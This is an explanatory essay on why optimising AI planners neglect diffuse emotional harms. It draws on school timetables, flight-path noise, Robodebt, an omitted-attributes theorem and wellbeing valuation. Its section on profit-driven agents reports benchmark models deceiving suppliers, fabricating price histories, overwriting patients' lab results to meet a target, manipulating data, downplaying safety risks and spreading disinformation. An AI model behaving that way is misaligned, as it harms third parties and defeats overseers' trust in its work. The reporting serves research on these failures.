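# How optimising AI planners can be made to count diffuse emotional harms

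## What an AI planner is and what counts as a diffuse emotional harm

An AI planner is a computer system that searches among possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective. The objective is the formula or goal that produces the score, and is called the reward function in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. A planner may choose a route for a car, set start times for a city's schools, or use a language model to draft policy options for officials. An effect left out of the objective does not change the score, however much it matters to the people who live with it. Diffuse emotional harms are losses such as grief, fear and distress that are easy to leave out in this way, especially when each person bears only a little or when the people who bear them had no part in the decision.

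### An everyday planner: Boston's school timetable

In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe a planner they built for Boston's school district, which in 2017 wanted new start times for its 125 schools. Start times affect pupils' sleep, and they also affect the budget because one bus can serve two schools in a morning if the second opens later. Transport took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

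After consulting residents, the district had four main goals: to have more high school students start after 8:00 a.m., have fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00 p.m., give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and put savings on buses back into classrooms. The planner's objective was a weighted average of goals like these. Each weight is a number that sets how much one kind of effect counts relative to the others, so if officials double the weight on teenagers' sleep, a timetable with a larger bus bill can rank first.

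Calculating the true cost of a timetable requires routing every bus in the city, and there are far too many possible timetables to do that for each one. The researchers therefore used a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they wanted. For each pair of schools, they scored how easily one bus could serve both at given times. A simple search program then started with some timetable, picked a few schools at random, found the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this with other schools until nothing improved.

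The result was very good by its own measures. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The district also expected to free up to $18 million for classrooms. But some elementary schools would have opened about two hours earlier, according to CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*. Parents told the district that earlier dismissal would mean paying for after-school care (WGBH, 2017), and one mother told WHDH that she would struggle to find a job that fitted around pickup. The district dropped the plan two weeks after approving it, and its superintendent conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

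That disruption was a side effect, a change that a plan causes but its objective does not include. None of the four goals measured how much a family's daily schedule would shift. The district had surveyed parents and staff about the times they preferred, and the researchers plotted satisfaction against the number of buses. But parents disagreed even within a single school, each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses, and schools with more disadvantaged pupils returned fewer answers. So a planner can miss a harm even when somebody has measured something close to it.

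Bertsimas and colleagues replied that the district could add the families' concerns to the formula as further objectives. That was possible only because the families' protests had revealed what was missing. Delarue and Martin changed the method when they later worked with San Francisco's schools. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, the team produced thousands of good-enough timetables and let officials explore them by ticking constraints in a spreadsheet. The researchers chose this approach because, they said, the competing objectives in such a problem are "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized".

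### Other planners, from cars to policy drafts

The general problem predates the Boston case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward has no term for the vase. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases but can't list everything a robot might break. The paper also notes that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, because there is no reason to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Negative externalities are the economist's term for harms to people outside a transaction.

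*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives an example closer to emotional harm. A self-driving car that minimises travel time drives fast through puddles and soaks nearby pedestrians. The researchers note that side effects like this, which don't stop the system from finishing its task, are typically hard to identify at the design stage. They also suspect that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but too minor for anyone to withdraw the product. If every road to the destination has puddles, someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable to keep a pedestrian dry, even though delay and soaking are not measured in the same unit.

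Language models fit the definition of a planner somewhat loosely. An official who asks one for ways to shorten hospital queues states an objective in words, and the model produces candidate plans, but usually no explicit formula ranks them. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, say such models can help policymakers collect, interpret and synthesise information, and are perhaps most capable at drafting. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) covers a larger role, in which AI agents are the policymakers, but only in simulation.

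A language model can leave out an effect even when the official would have been glad to hear of it. Fourie and colleagues point out that what is absent from a model's training text is largely absent from its output, and that the text comes mostly from a few languages and countries. This probably matters more for some emotional harms than for others. The internet has plenty of writing about grief, but it may well have few accounts of how a particular policy felt to people who seldom write online or whose language the training data barely covers.

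### Three features of diffuse emotional harm

A diffuse emotional harm is psychological. The loss is in what people feel, whatever the plan also does to their bodies or finances. The harm is typically small for each person and typically falls on third parties, meaning people affected by a plan who are neither its author nor its intended beneficiaries. The soaked pedestrian's irritation has all three features. Smallness and third-party status are matters of degree, and either can occur without the other.

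Each of these features is a separate reason an effect may be left out of an objective. Feelings produce no invoice and often no injury report. A loss that is small for each person can fall below an analyst's threshold for recording effects, even if a hundred thousand people suffer it. Third parties seldom take part in writing the objective.

Some cases fit the definition less neatly. A murder victim's family are third parties, since crime figures count only the person who died, but their grief is large, and for a court hearing a single case it isn't diffuse. For a planner that allocates police patrols across a city for ten years, the grief does belong in the category, even though each family's share is enormous, because it will fall on many households that no one can name in advance. The planner's objective most likely counts homicides, which captures some of the grief indirectly because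 fewer murders mean fewer bereaved families. But it still gives the grief the wrong weight whenever the planner has to trade murders against burglaries or overtime pay.

Annoyance from a new flight path is nearly the reverse, since it is slight for most people but affects a great many. A federal appeals court ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *City of Phoenix, Arizona v. Michael P. Huerta and Federal Aviation Administration* (2017), describes one such change, which people planned without AI. In September 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved routes at Phoenix's airport, and one new path increased air traffic over historic neighbourhoods and parks by 300%. FAA staff had modelled the noise, and their software predicted an increase large enough to be "potentially controversial" in two areas. The FAA exempted the routes from further environmental review because the increase did not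 meet its criteria for a "significant" impact. In the two weeks after the routes changed, the airport received more noise complaints than in the whole of the previous year.

Complaints are a rough guide to distress, because a few furious households can file many of them. Some residents also reported broken sleep and rattling windows, which are more than mild annoyances. Still, the analysis did include the noise, but a threshold then reduced its counted effect to zero. The FAA later reconvened a working group to review the routes, but the group's stated objectives did not include noise reduction. The D.C. Circuit held that the agency's approval of the routes had been arbitrary and capricious.

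Fear of something that never happens is still real, so it counts as a harm under the definition. In January 2018 the authorities in Hawaii sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state and took 38 minutes to correct it. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, groups the tweets that followed by theme, and one theme is shock, fear, panic or terror. One person woke to the alert, started crying and phoned their parents. The false alarm would score zero under an objective that counts only deaths, injuries and damaged buildings.

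Researchers can measure fear separately from the physical outcome that people fear. In *Psychological distress and the perception of radiation risks*, Suzuki, Yabe and colleagues (2015) surveyed people evacuated from around the Fukushima nuclear plant. They measured distress with the K6, a short screening questionnaire, and separately asked how likely respondents thought immediate, delayed or inherited health effects were. Neither measure required anyone to have fallen ill from radiation. The definition leaves open the harder question of whether a planner should give full weight to a fear based on a mistaken belief.

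Distress that leaves no medical trace counts too. After a chemical contaminated the water supply of Charleston, West Virginia, in 2014, 37% of the people who answered a household survey were worried "all the time" during the emergency. Ninety days later the figure was 17%, and the share who were not worried at all had risen from 24% to 44%, according to *Self-Reported Household Impacts of Large-Scale Chemical Contamination of the Public Water Supply*. This worry was self-reported, not diagnosed. Someone whose worry fades after a month may never see a doctor, so an analyst who relied on hospital records would probably find very little.

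### Neighbouring kinds of harm, and the argument of "Risk of What?"

Diffuse emotional harm is easiest to distinguish from physical harm. Aircraft noise, for example, can damage people's health and annoy them, and an objective that counts the health damage doesn't automatically count the annoyance. Diagnosed psychiatric injury is closer because it involves the same kind of suffering, but a clinician has found that it passes a threshold, so it is entered in medical records and has some chance of being counted in an official analysis. Much of the recent attention has gone to the distress that a chatbot causes its own user in conversation. That distress can be very grave, but it falls on the person using the system, and the company that runs the chatbot at least knows that this person exists.

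The last two distinctions matter for reading *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI safety should cover psychological harm. Most of the team work at the University of York, several in system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to keep the risk of harm from a system at an acceptable level. The field spread through industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and for decades it dealt mainly with physical harm to people, property and the environment. Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and deliberately include passing frustration or sadness. They think a definition that required a diagnosis would fail to reflect what people actually experience.

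Fearnley and colleagues cite a precedent for including psychological harm. Social media also caused harm that older safety rules did not cover, and legislators responded; Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". They add that psychologists now have decent tools for assessing distress, so engineers could include it in the risk assessments they already carry out. They argue that counting even minor distress as harm would not make every system unsafe, because a system is safe if its risks are acceptable, and many small psychological risks will be.

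They exclude systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms, for two reasons. First, systemic harms are indirect and slow, they depend on politics, culture and the economy, and engineers cannot identify them from a system's outputs. Second, including them would make "safety" mean avoiding every bad outcome, which would give the discipline too much to cover and make the concept vague.

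The practical reason is a problem for diffuse emotional harms because many of them are also indirect and slow. How much an earlier school day distresses a parent depends on employers, childcare and the parent's other children. Most of the paper's examples concern a system's own users, such as a chatbot that told someone to "please die" and a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide. A few come closer to involving third parties. One is a telephone assistant for patients that might take all the easy consultations and leave clinicians with only the hard ones, so that the clinicians burn out sooner. Another is software that falsely accused people of being in debt, where Fearnley and colleagues reasonably suppose that the accused suffered some distress. The argument therefore supports counting feelings in general more firmly than it supports counting the feelings of people affected only indirectly.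 A flight path or a timetable is still much more tractable than institutional racism, since the plan is definite and an analyst can count the people it affects.

Two of the same researchers have since stepped back from advocacy. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the meaning of "safety" has expanded to include milder harms to mental wellbeing, and decline to judge whether this is progress. They also note that current laws do not define psychological harm, which makes it hard to say which risks cause it, both in AI and well beyond it.

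### How cost-benefit analysis adds effects up

Governments were comparing plans by formula long before anyone had an AI planner. In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst lists everyone a project affects and puts a sum of money on each effect, often by asking what people would pay to have it or to avoid it. The analyst then discounts later years and adds everything together:

net present value = Σₜ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

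Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate, which makes a pound next year count for slightly less than a pound today. The option with the highest total ranks first. A planner's weighted objective, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, is a similar sum, in which each x is an effect and each w is its weight. Leaving an effect out of either sum gives the same total as including it at a value of zero. An analyst may describe distress elsewhere in the document, but that does not change the total.

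A human analyst has some protection that a machine lacks. People read newspapers and can reject a total that looks absurd. They also compare only a handful of options, whereas Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for Boston. A proof shows that, under certain conditions, a planner's search makes the omitted harms grow.

In the Phoenix dispute, putting even a small value on avoiding noise could have changed which routes looked better. The City claimed that bringing back the old routes, with the new satellite guidance, would cost airlines only $700,000 a year more in fuel than the new ones. It also alleged that the new routes exposed 40,000 more residents to noise loud enough to disrupt speech. That works out to $17.50 per resident per year. On these two items alone, the old routes are better if avoiding the noise is worth more than that to the average resident,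 but a planner that gives noise no value will always choose the new ones. Researchers can estimate such a value, for example with the WELLBY, a unit equal to a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year. The calculation is rough because it ignores whatever else the new routes offered, and both figures come from the City, which was pressing the FAA to restore the old routes and soon afterwards took it to court.

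## Why an optimiser increases the harms its objective leaves out

A planner with no term for distress in its objective tends to cause more of it, even without seeking it, because the things people value compete for the same money, time and space. Giving up something that earns no score frees resources for something that does. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about the outcome of such trade-offs when the search continues long enough.

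### The theorem on omitted attributes

Their model describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about, such as money saved or peace of mind. The person's utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes draw on shared resources, which the model represents with a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the planner a proxy objective containing only some of the L attributes, and the planner changes the world step by step to increase that proxy alone.

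If the planner settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits will be at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. Lowering it a little would free resources that the planner could use to improve an attribute that does count. That would raise the planner's score, so the state could not have been its best. This holds however much people care about the omitted attributes, because the score doesn't depend on them.

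Driving an attribute to its floor may be worthwhile if the gains elsewhere are worth more. The main theorem gives conditions under which it must eventually do harm overall. They concern the set of states that are both feasible, C(s) ≤ 0, and at least as good as a given utility level u, U(s) ≥ u. If this set is compact for every u, then for any u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy. Compact means closed and bounded, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the typical cause. Under some technical conditions, the sets are compact if the utility added by each further unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero.

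The paper illustrates this with a system that ranks posts for a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state is an even split of 5 each, for a total of 20. If the proxy adds up only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, a planner starting from the even split raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets diversity and wellbeing fall to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1. In the paper's own run, which starts from a chronological or random ranking, utility rises for a while before it falls, so early results would have looked encouraging.

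The theorem depends on each of its conditions. If one attribute can improve without using resources the others need, the planner has no reason to lower them. For example, a shorter bus route may save fuel without making anyone's morning worse. If the floor is high, the omitted attribute still falls to it, but the person may be better off overall, as when a plan saves a lot of money and can at worst mildly irritate a neighbourhood. Compactness fails if attributes can be exchanged at a constant rate without limit. When utility and resource use are both plain sums, for instance, the planner can keep swapping one unit of comfort for a unit of money of equal value, and total utility never falls. The theorem also assumes that the planner can change the omitted attributes and that nobody revises the objective. Relaxing either assumption can make the planner useful again, and several planning methods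 do this.

A real plan can do only finite harm, because it affects a finite number of people who can each suffer only so much, so the theorem's unlimited losses are an idealisation. The result about floors is probably more useful for diffuse emotional harms, since it predicts that a planner will keep adding to distress until no remaining plan can raise its score by doing so.

Other theoretical results are more favourable to incomplete objectives. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) is named after the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper defines the true goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the proxy and ξ is the gap between the two, and classifies what happens to G as a planner pushes M ever higher. In the worst case G falls to its minimum, and in the best case it rises with M to its maximum. The outcome depends a lot on whether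 the gap widens faster than the proxy grows.

### A worked example: closing clinics

Suppose a planner may close any number x of a region's 100 local clinics. Closing x clinics saves £x million and causes distress valued at £0.01x² million, so each closure adds more distress than the one before. The first adds the equivalent of £10,000, perhaps because there is another clinic nearby. The hundredth adds £1.99 million, because it leaves patients with no local clinic at all.

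net gain = x − 0.01x²

When x clinics are closed, closing one more adds about £(1 − 0.02x) million to the net gain. This addition falls to zero at x = 50, so the best choice is to close 50 clinics, which saves £50 million, causes £25 million of distress and leaves a net gain of £25 million. A planner without the distress term maximises x alone, so it closes all 100 clinics and causes £100 million of distress, which cancels the whole saving.

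Including distress at the wrong weight can be just as bad as leaving it out. If the planner multiplies the distress term by a weight w, it closes 50/w clinics, up to a maximum of 100.

| Weight on distress | Clinics closed | Savings (£m) | Distress (£m) | True net gain (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Half the true weight | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| True weight | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
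| Double the true weight | 25 | 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 |

If the planner gives distress half its true weight, the region gains nothing overall, while doubling the weight loses only a quarter of the possible gain. This asymmetry is specific to the example, so it doesn't show that planners should generally err on the side of too much weight. If the distress amounted to only 0.005x², closing all 100 clinics would be the right choice, with a net gain of £50 million. A planner that ignored distress would make that choice, but one that doubled the weight on distress would close only 50, for a net gain of £37.5 million.

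The example also shows why the strength of the search matters. If the law allowed only ten closures, the planner would close ten with or without the distress term, and the region would gain £9 million either way. The omission does damage only once the planner can close more than 50. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But it also proves that, however little information the designers can supply, some proxy will improve on the status quo if they limit the agent's capabilities enough.

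### Six ways the harm drops out

The clinic planner ignored distress because its formula had no variable for it. Adding one fixes this, but someone has to notice that it is missing, and some harms become visible only when separate facts are combined. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate computers on everyday hazards, such as allergies and medication interactions, each split between two facts that look harmless on their own. A catering system might have fields for the menu and a guest's allergies but none for whether the guest falls ill. A variable for what happens to each person would catch more of these cases than extra fields for records.

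Sometimes the variable exists but nobody has data for it, and a program may then treat the missing value as zero. A household survey, like the one after Charleston's water contamination, can supply the data. Without a survey, a range taken from similar events can be used instead. A planner that only adds up numbers can't use a description in words, which is a problem for effects classed as unmonetisable in the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraisal.

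Reporting thresholds exclude measured harms, as happened with the aircraft noise in Phoenix. If a rule ignores losses below £10 a head, a plan that costs each of a million people £4 is recorded as costing nothing, although it costs £4 million in total. The analyst should apply the threshold to the total loss.

The people who write an objective, or who rate a language model's answers during training, seldom bear the side effects. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, finds a similar gap in safety tests, which generally look for harm to the user giving the instructions. Its example is smart-home equipment, such as locks and home assistants, which also affects people who never instructed the agent. Developers could recruit the people affected to set weights and judge outputs, although children and future residents would still need someone to represent them.

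A planner that scores its plans after one year will miss grief that comes in the third, and a longer horizon may not be enough to capture it. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tests agents that buy produce for a simulated business, where a bad decision may lose customers later. A fixed buying rule earned $6,412 a quarter, a scripted expert $10,795 and a solver $16,923, so there is a lot to gain from planning well. But losing a customer eventually reduces the agent's own profit, whereas the grief of former patients may never show up in a health authority's accounts. In that case, a longer horizon helps only if the objective also has a term for grief.

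Rounding can delete a harm even when the rest of the calculation is right. Suppose a plan lowers the life satisfaction of each of 500,000 people by 0.004 points for a year. A planner that stores each change to two decimal places records 0.00 for everyone, but the total loss is 2,000 WELLBYs. Adding up the changes before rounding avoids this error.

A plan can have several of these failures at once, in which case fixing one may change nothing. Adding a variable for distress has no effect if there is no data for it, and a good survey has no effect if every answer falls below the threshold for being counted.

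### The pandemic experiment

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how faulty objectives affect systems that learn by trial and error. The systems were small neural networks from an earlier generation of AI, and each learned one task in a simulator. The team built nine faulty proxy objectives for four tasks, trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, and scored the results by the true objective.

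One task was to manage a pandemic in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the planner received test results and could raise, lower or maintain the severity of social distancing rules on a five-stage scale. The true objective balanced public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost.

Larger networks learned to tighten the rules earlier, which scored well on the proxy because it kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. But it meant imposing strict rules while the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues considered politically damaging and liable to cause unrest. As the networks grew, the proxy score rose and the true score fell, dropping suddenly at a certain size. Giving the planner better information through more random testing left the proxy score about the same and slightly lowered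 the true score.

Political cost is fairly closely related to distress, though not identical to it, because it represents how people react to restrictions they see no reason for. The researchers also chose its value, so someone who thinks early restrictions are worth some resentment might well prefer the larger network's policy.

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true score. Four of the five that used the wrong variables or monitored only part of the system did so, but only one of the four that just gave something the wrong weight. In the pandemic task, for example, underweighting health did not lower the true score. This is more reassuring than the clinic example, where half the weight was as bad as none, but nine cases are too few to support a general rule.

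The traffic task shows how a planner can improve an average by making a few people worse off. The true objective was to shorten commutes, and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a busy motorway, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road, so the other drivers went faster but the passengers in the stopped cars couldn't join the motorway.

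Checking the proxies against the true objective beforehand would have given little warning. In most cases the two had a clear positive correlation, even where optimising the proxy harmed the true objective.

### Language-model agents with profit goals

Tests from 2025 and 2026 put language models in charge of simulated businesses or gave them business targets. The simplest design scores an agent on money alone. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each of the three models started with $500 and instructions to make as much money as it could. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Grok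 4.7 hid duplicate shipments, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the earlier Claude Opus 5 had set a record of $11,182 while ignoring customer complaints that should have led to refunds.

These agents treated suppliers and customers roughly as the theorem predicts for anything the score leaves out. A profit goal doesn't always have this effect, though. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran competing firms in a simulated coffee market with the goal of maximising net income, and the researchers observed no misconduct. No agent tried to collude with its rival or even messaged it. The three models in the vending test didn't collude either.

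*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) isolated the effect of the goal by adding one paragraph to the models' instructions and holding everything else fixed. The paragraph made profitability the model's primary objective, but also included a warning against failing to report material risks. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products, and each read a document containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that four was still below the threshold for telling the board. Another concerned a bathroom cleaner on the borderline between two official categories of eye irritant. The people at risk were workers and customers, who had no part in the assessment.

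Over 3,600 trials, models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often when they had a profit goal. Their recommendations to alert the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. They acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their written reasoning with or without the goal, but with the goal they rated the same facts as less severe.

A follow-up tested other goals on four models. "Maximize efficiency" raised dismissals by 9.7 points, while a safety goal alone barely changed them. A goal that combined profit with safety raised them by 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance, and milder wording about "reasonable diligence" raised them by about the same amount. The effect may therefore depend less on profit than on having almost any business objective. It also varied by model, from no shift in Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 20 points in OpenAI's o4-mini, and every model flagged unmistakable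 danger. The effect appears only where the evidence is open to interpretation, as evidence of diffuse emotional harm usually is.

So's models were only given instructions, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences, which is closer to the process in the theorem. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The models behaved this way even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

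Stating a value in an AI agent's instructions does not seem to make the agent weigh it reliably. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 40 scenarios whose instructions stated ethical, legal or safety rules and set a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as data-entry errors and overwrote them.

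In a 2026 version covering 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. When later asked to judge its own conduct, each of the 11 models that broke the rules called it unethical in at least 60% of its violating runs. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when doing a very similar task for a grant renewal. Other language models judged the runs, and the scenarios are artificial, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting behaviour at work.

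Not all such harm comes from optimisation in the theorem's sense. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents choose memes to post in a simulated market. Outside the market, the models judged 81 of 92 memes harmful. Inside it, under a threat to their survival, they acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes. Yet harmful choices didn't raise earnings, and the more ethical agents earned more. The agents' harmful choices apparently came more from misjudging what would raise their score than from trading other people's welfare for a higher one.

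It can also be hard to tell whether a model that avoids harm is weighing people's welfare or is just cautious. *ManagerBench* (2025) tests this by giving models a choice between achieving an operational goal, such as a larger crop, and a safer option that performs worse. In one set of scenarios, pursuing the goal harms people, and in a matching set it harms only objects. A model that chooses the safer option in both sets is cautious in general. None of these tests measured how outsiders felt. A comparison like the one in *ManagerBench* could test for diffuse emotional harm by offering one plan that slightly distresses thousands of people and another that distresses nobody.

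### Was a missing term the cause in Boston?

A term missing from the objective explains a bad outcome only if somebody chose the plan because it scored best and including the term would have changed the choice. Boston's school timetable comes close to meeting both conditions. A planner ranked a great many timetables by score without counting disruption to families, and counting it would very likely have favoured a timetable with fewer drastic changes.

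But the old timetable left out a harm too, the sleep that teenagers lost to early starts. Bertsimas and colleagues cite medical evidence that early starts at high school harm teenagers' development, and they describe the usual ad hoc methods of setting school hours as expensive and often inequitable. Their planner's objective included one diffuse harm, lost sleep, but left out another, disruption. Counting both would not have removed the conflict between them. Because schools shared buses, later starts for teenagers tended to require earlier starts for younger children, and a heavy enough weight on disruption would have kept many teenagers on early starts.

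Bertsimas explained the protests differently. "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," he said, according to K-12 Dive. The losses were large for some families, while the benefits of extra sleep were spread over thousands of pupils. If the harm had been a slight annoyance to every household in the city, there might have been no protest, and the district would probably have gone ahead.

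The district shelved the new start times but kept working with the same team, K-12 Dive reported. The team's program for planning bus routes had already cut the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. New routes can also inconvenience families, but they don't change school hours, so the objective probably left out less harm.

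### Robodebt: automation without an optimiser

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a common example of a computer system that did not account for human suffering. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits, and wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, according to The New Daily (2026). Some went without food, and some took their own lives.

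The automated system applied one rule to each case rather than searching for the best plan. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they rightly claimed benefits. Because the system had no alternatives to rank, adding a term for distress would not have changed its results.

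The officials who set up and ran the Robodebt scheme had alternatives. A royal commission's final report later criticised them for giving "little thought" to the effect on welfare recipients, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*. That harm seems to have been left out of people's deliberations rather than a formula, but the omission was probably not the main failure. The scheme was unlawful, and the summary at the head of the judgment by Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, refers to ministers' and public servants' failure to establish this, and to "knowledge of or reckless indifference to" it. A careful estimate of distress might have persuaded someone to stop the scheme, but a proper check of its legality should have been enough.

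Compensation came late. The parties first settled a class action in 2021, and group members received about A$112 million the following year, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, after the royal commission had uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the government expected payments to begin before the end of 2026. The New Daily put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, so the government eventually paid for much of the harm its officials had overlooked.

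Even then the count was incomplete, because under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 lost the right to claim, however much distress the false debt had caused them.

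## How wellbeing research puts a figure on distress

The two sides in the Robodebt case agreed on compensation years after the harm, but a planner needs a figure in advance, in the same unit as the other effects in its objective. Distress has no market price, so economists infer its value from what people choose, what they say they would pay, or how satisfied they are with their lives.

### Choices, stated prices and life satisfaction

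Revealed preference means inferring a value from behaviour. If two houses differ only in aircraft noise and the noisier one sells for £5,000 less, its buyer accepted the noise in return for about £5,000. The evidence comes from real spending, but it exists for few effects, mainly those that show up in house prices or wages. Houses that differ in only one respect are also hard to find. And the method assumes buyers know how the noise will affect them. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which supplements the Green Book, people often mispredict what will make them happy, and the homes and jobs they choose don't always show how they will feel afterwards.

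In a stated preference study, researchers ask people how much they would pay to avoid an effect, or how much money they would accept to put up with it. The method can cover almost anything a questionnaire can describe, including the value of knowing that a place exists. But respondents don't actually pay, and those who guess the survey's purpose may exaggerate to influence a policy. The order of the questions can also change the answers.

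Wellbeing valuation compares the life satisfaction of people who have had some experience with that of similar people who have not, without asking anyone to name a price. Survey respondents answer the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. MacLennan and Stead (2021), in *Wellbeing discussion paper*, set out the reasoning behind the Treasury's method. They consider wellbeing valuation less prone to bias in some cases because the survey doesn't draw attention to the change being valued.

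The Treasury treats wellbeing valuation as a fallback. Analysts should start with any value the government has already agreed, then try market prices, then revealed preference. If those fail, they turn to life satisfaction, provided a survey or trial has measured the effect.

### From a survey answer to a sum of money

The first step, usually the hardest, is to estimate how much the event itself changes life satisfaction. People who live under a flight path may be poorer or less healthy than others, so they might report lower satisfaction even if the planes stopped. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who takes part. Natural experiments, such as lottery wins or stock market crashes, can be nearly as good. HM Treasury has less confidence in one-off surveys that compare people who made different choices because, for example, happier people may be more likely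 to volunteer.

The second step is to multiply the change by the number of people affected and by its duration in years. An effect that lasts six months counts for half as much as one that lasts a year. This gives a total in WELLBYs. The last step converts the total to money at £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000:

value = change in life satisfaction × people × years × £13,000

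Suppose a trial finds that a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. The benefit is then £2,600 per participant in each year, with a range of £2,000 to £3,200. The Treasury also lists estimates from published research, which it offers as illustrations and not as official values:

| Change | Effect on life satisfaction | Value per person per year | Strength of evidence |
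|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime aircraft noise above 55 decibels | −0.147 | £1,911 | High |
| Unemployment, apart from the lost income | −0.46 | £5,980 | High |
| From moderate to mild loneliness | +0.7 | £9,100 | Cause and effect unclear |

In Phoenix, the City's figures implied a break-even value of $17.50 per resident per year. The British noise estimate is more than a hundred times that. Many people in Phoenix may have lost much less than the people in the British study, who lived with noise above 55 decibels. But $17.50 is only about a thousandth of the value of a WELLBY, so on those figures even a tiny average loss would have favoured the old routes.

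### Where the £13,000 comes from

The figure is the midpoint of two estimates. HM Treasury derived the lower one from the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning one year of life in full health. The government already valued a QALY at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. To convert this into WELLBYs, the Treasury needed to know how many points of life satisfaction separate full health from a state as bad as death.

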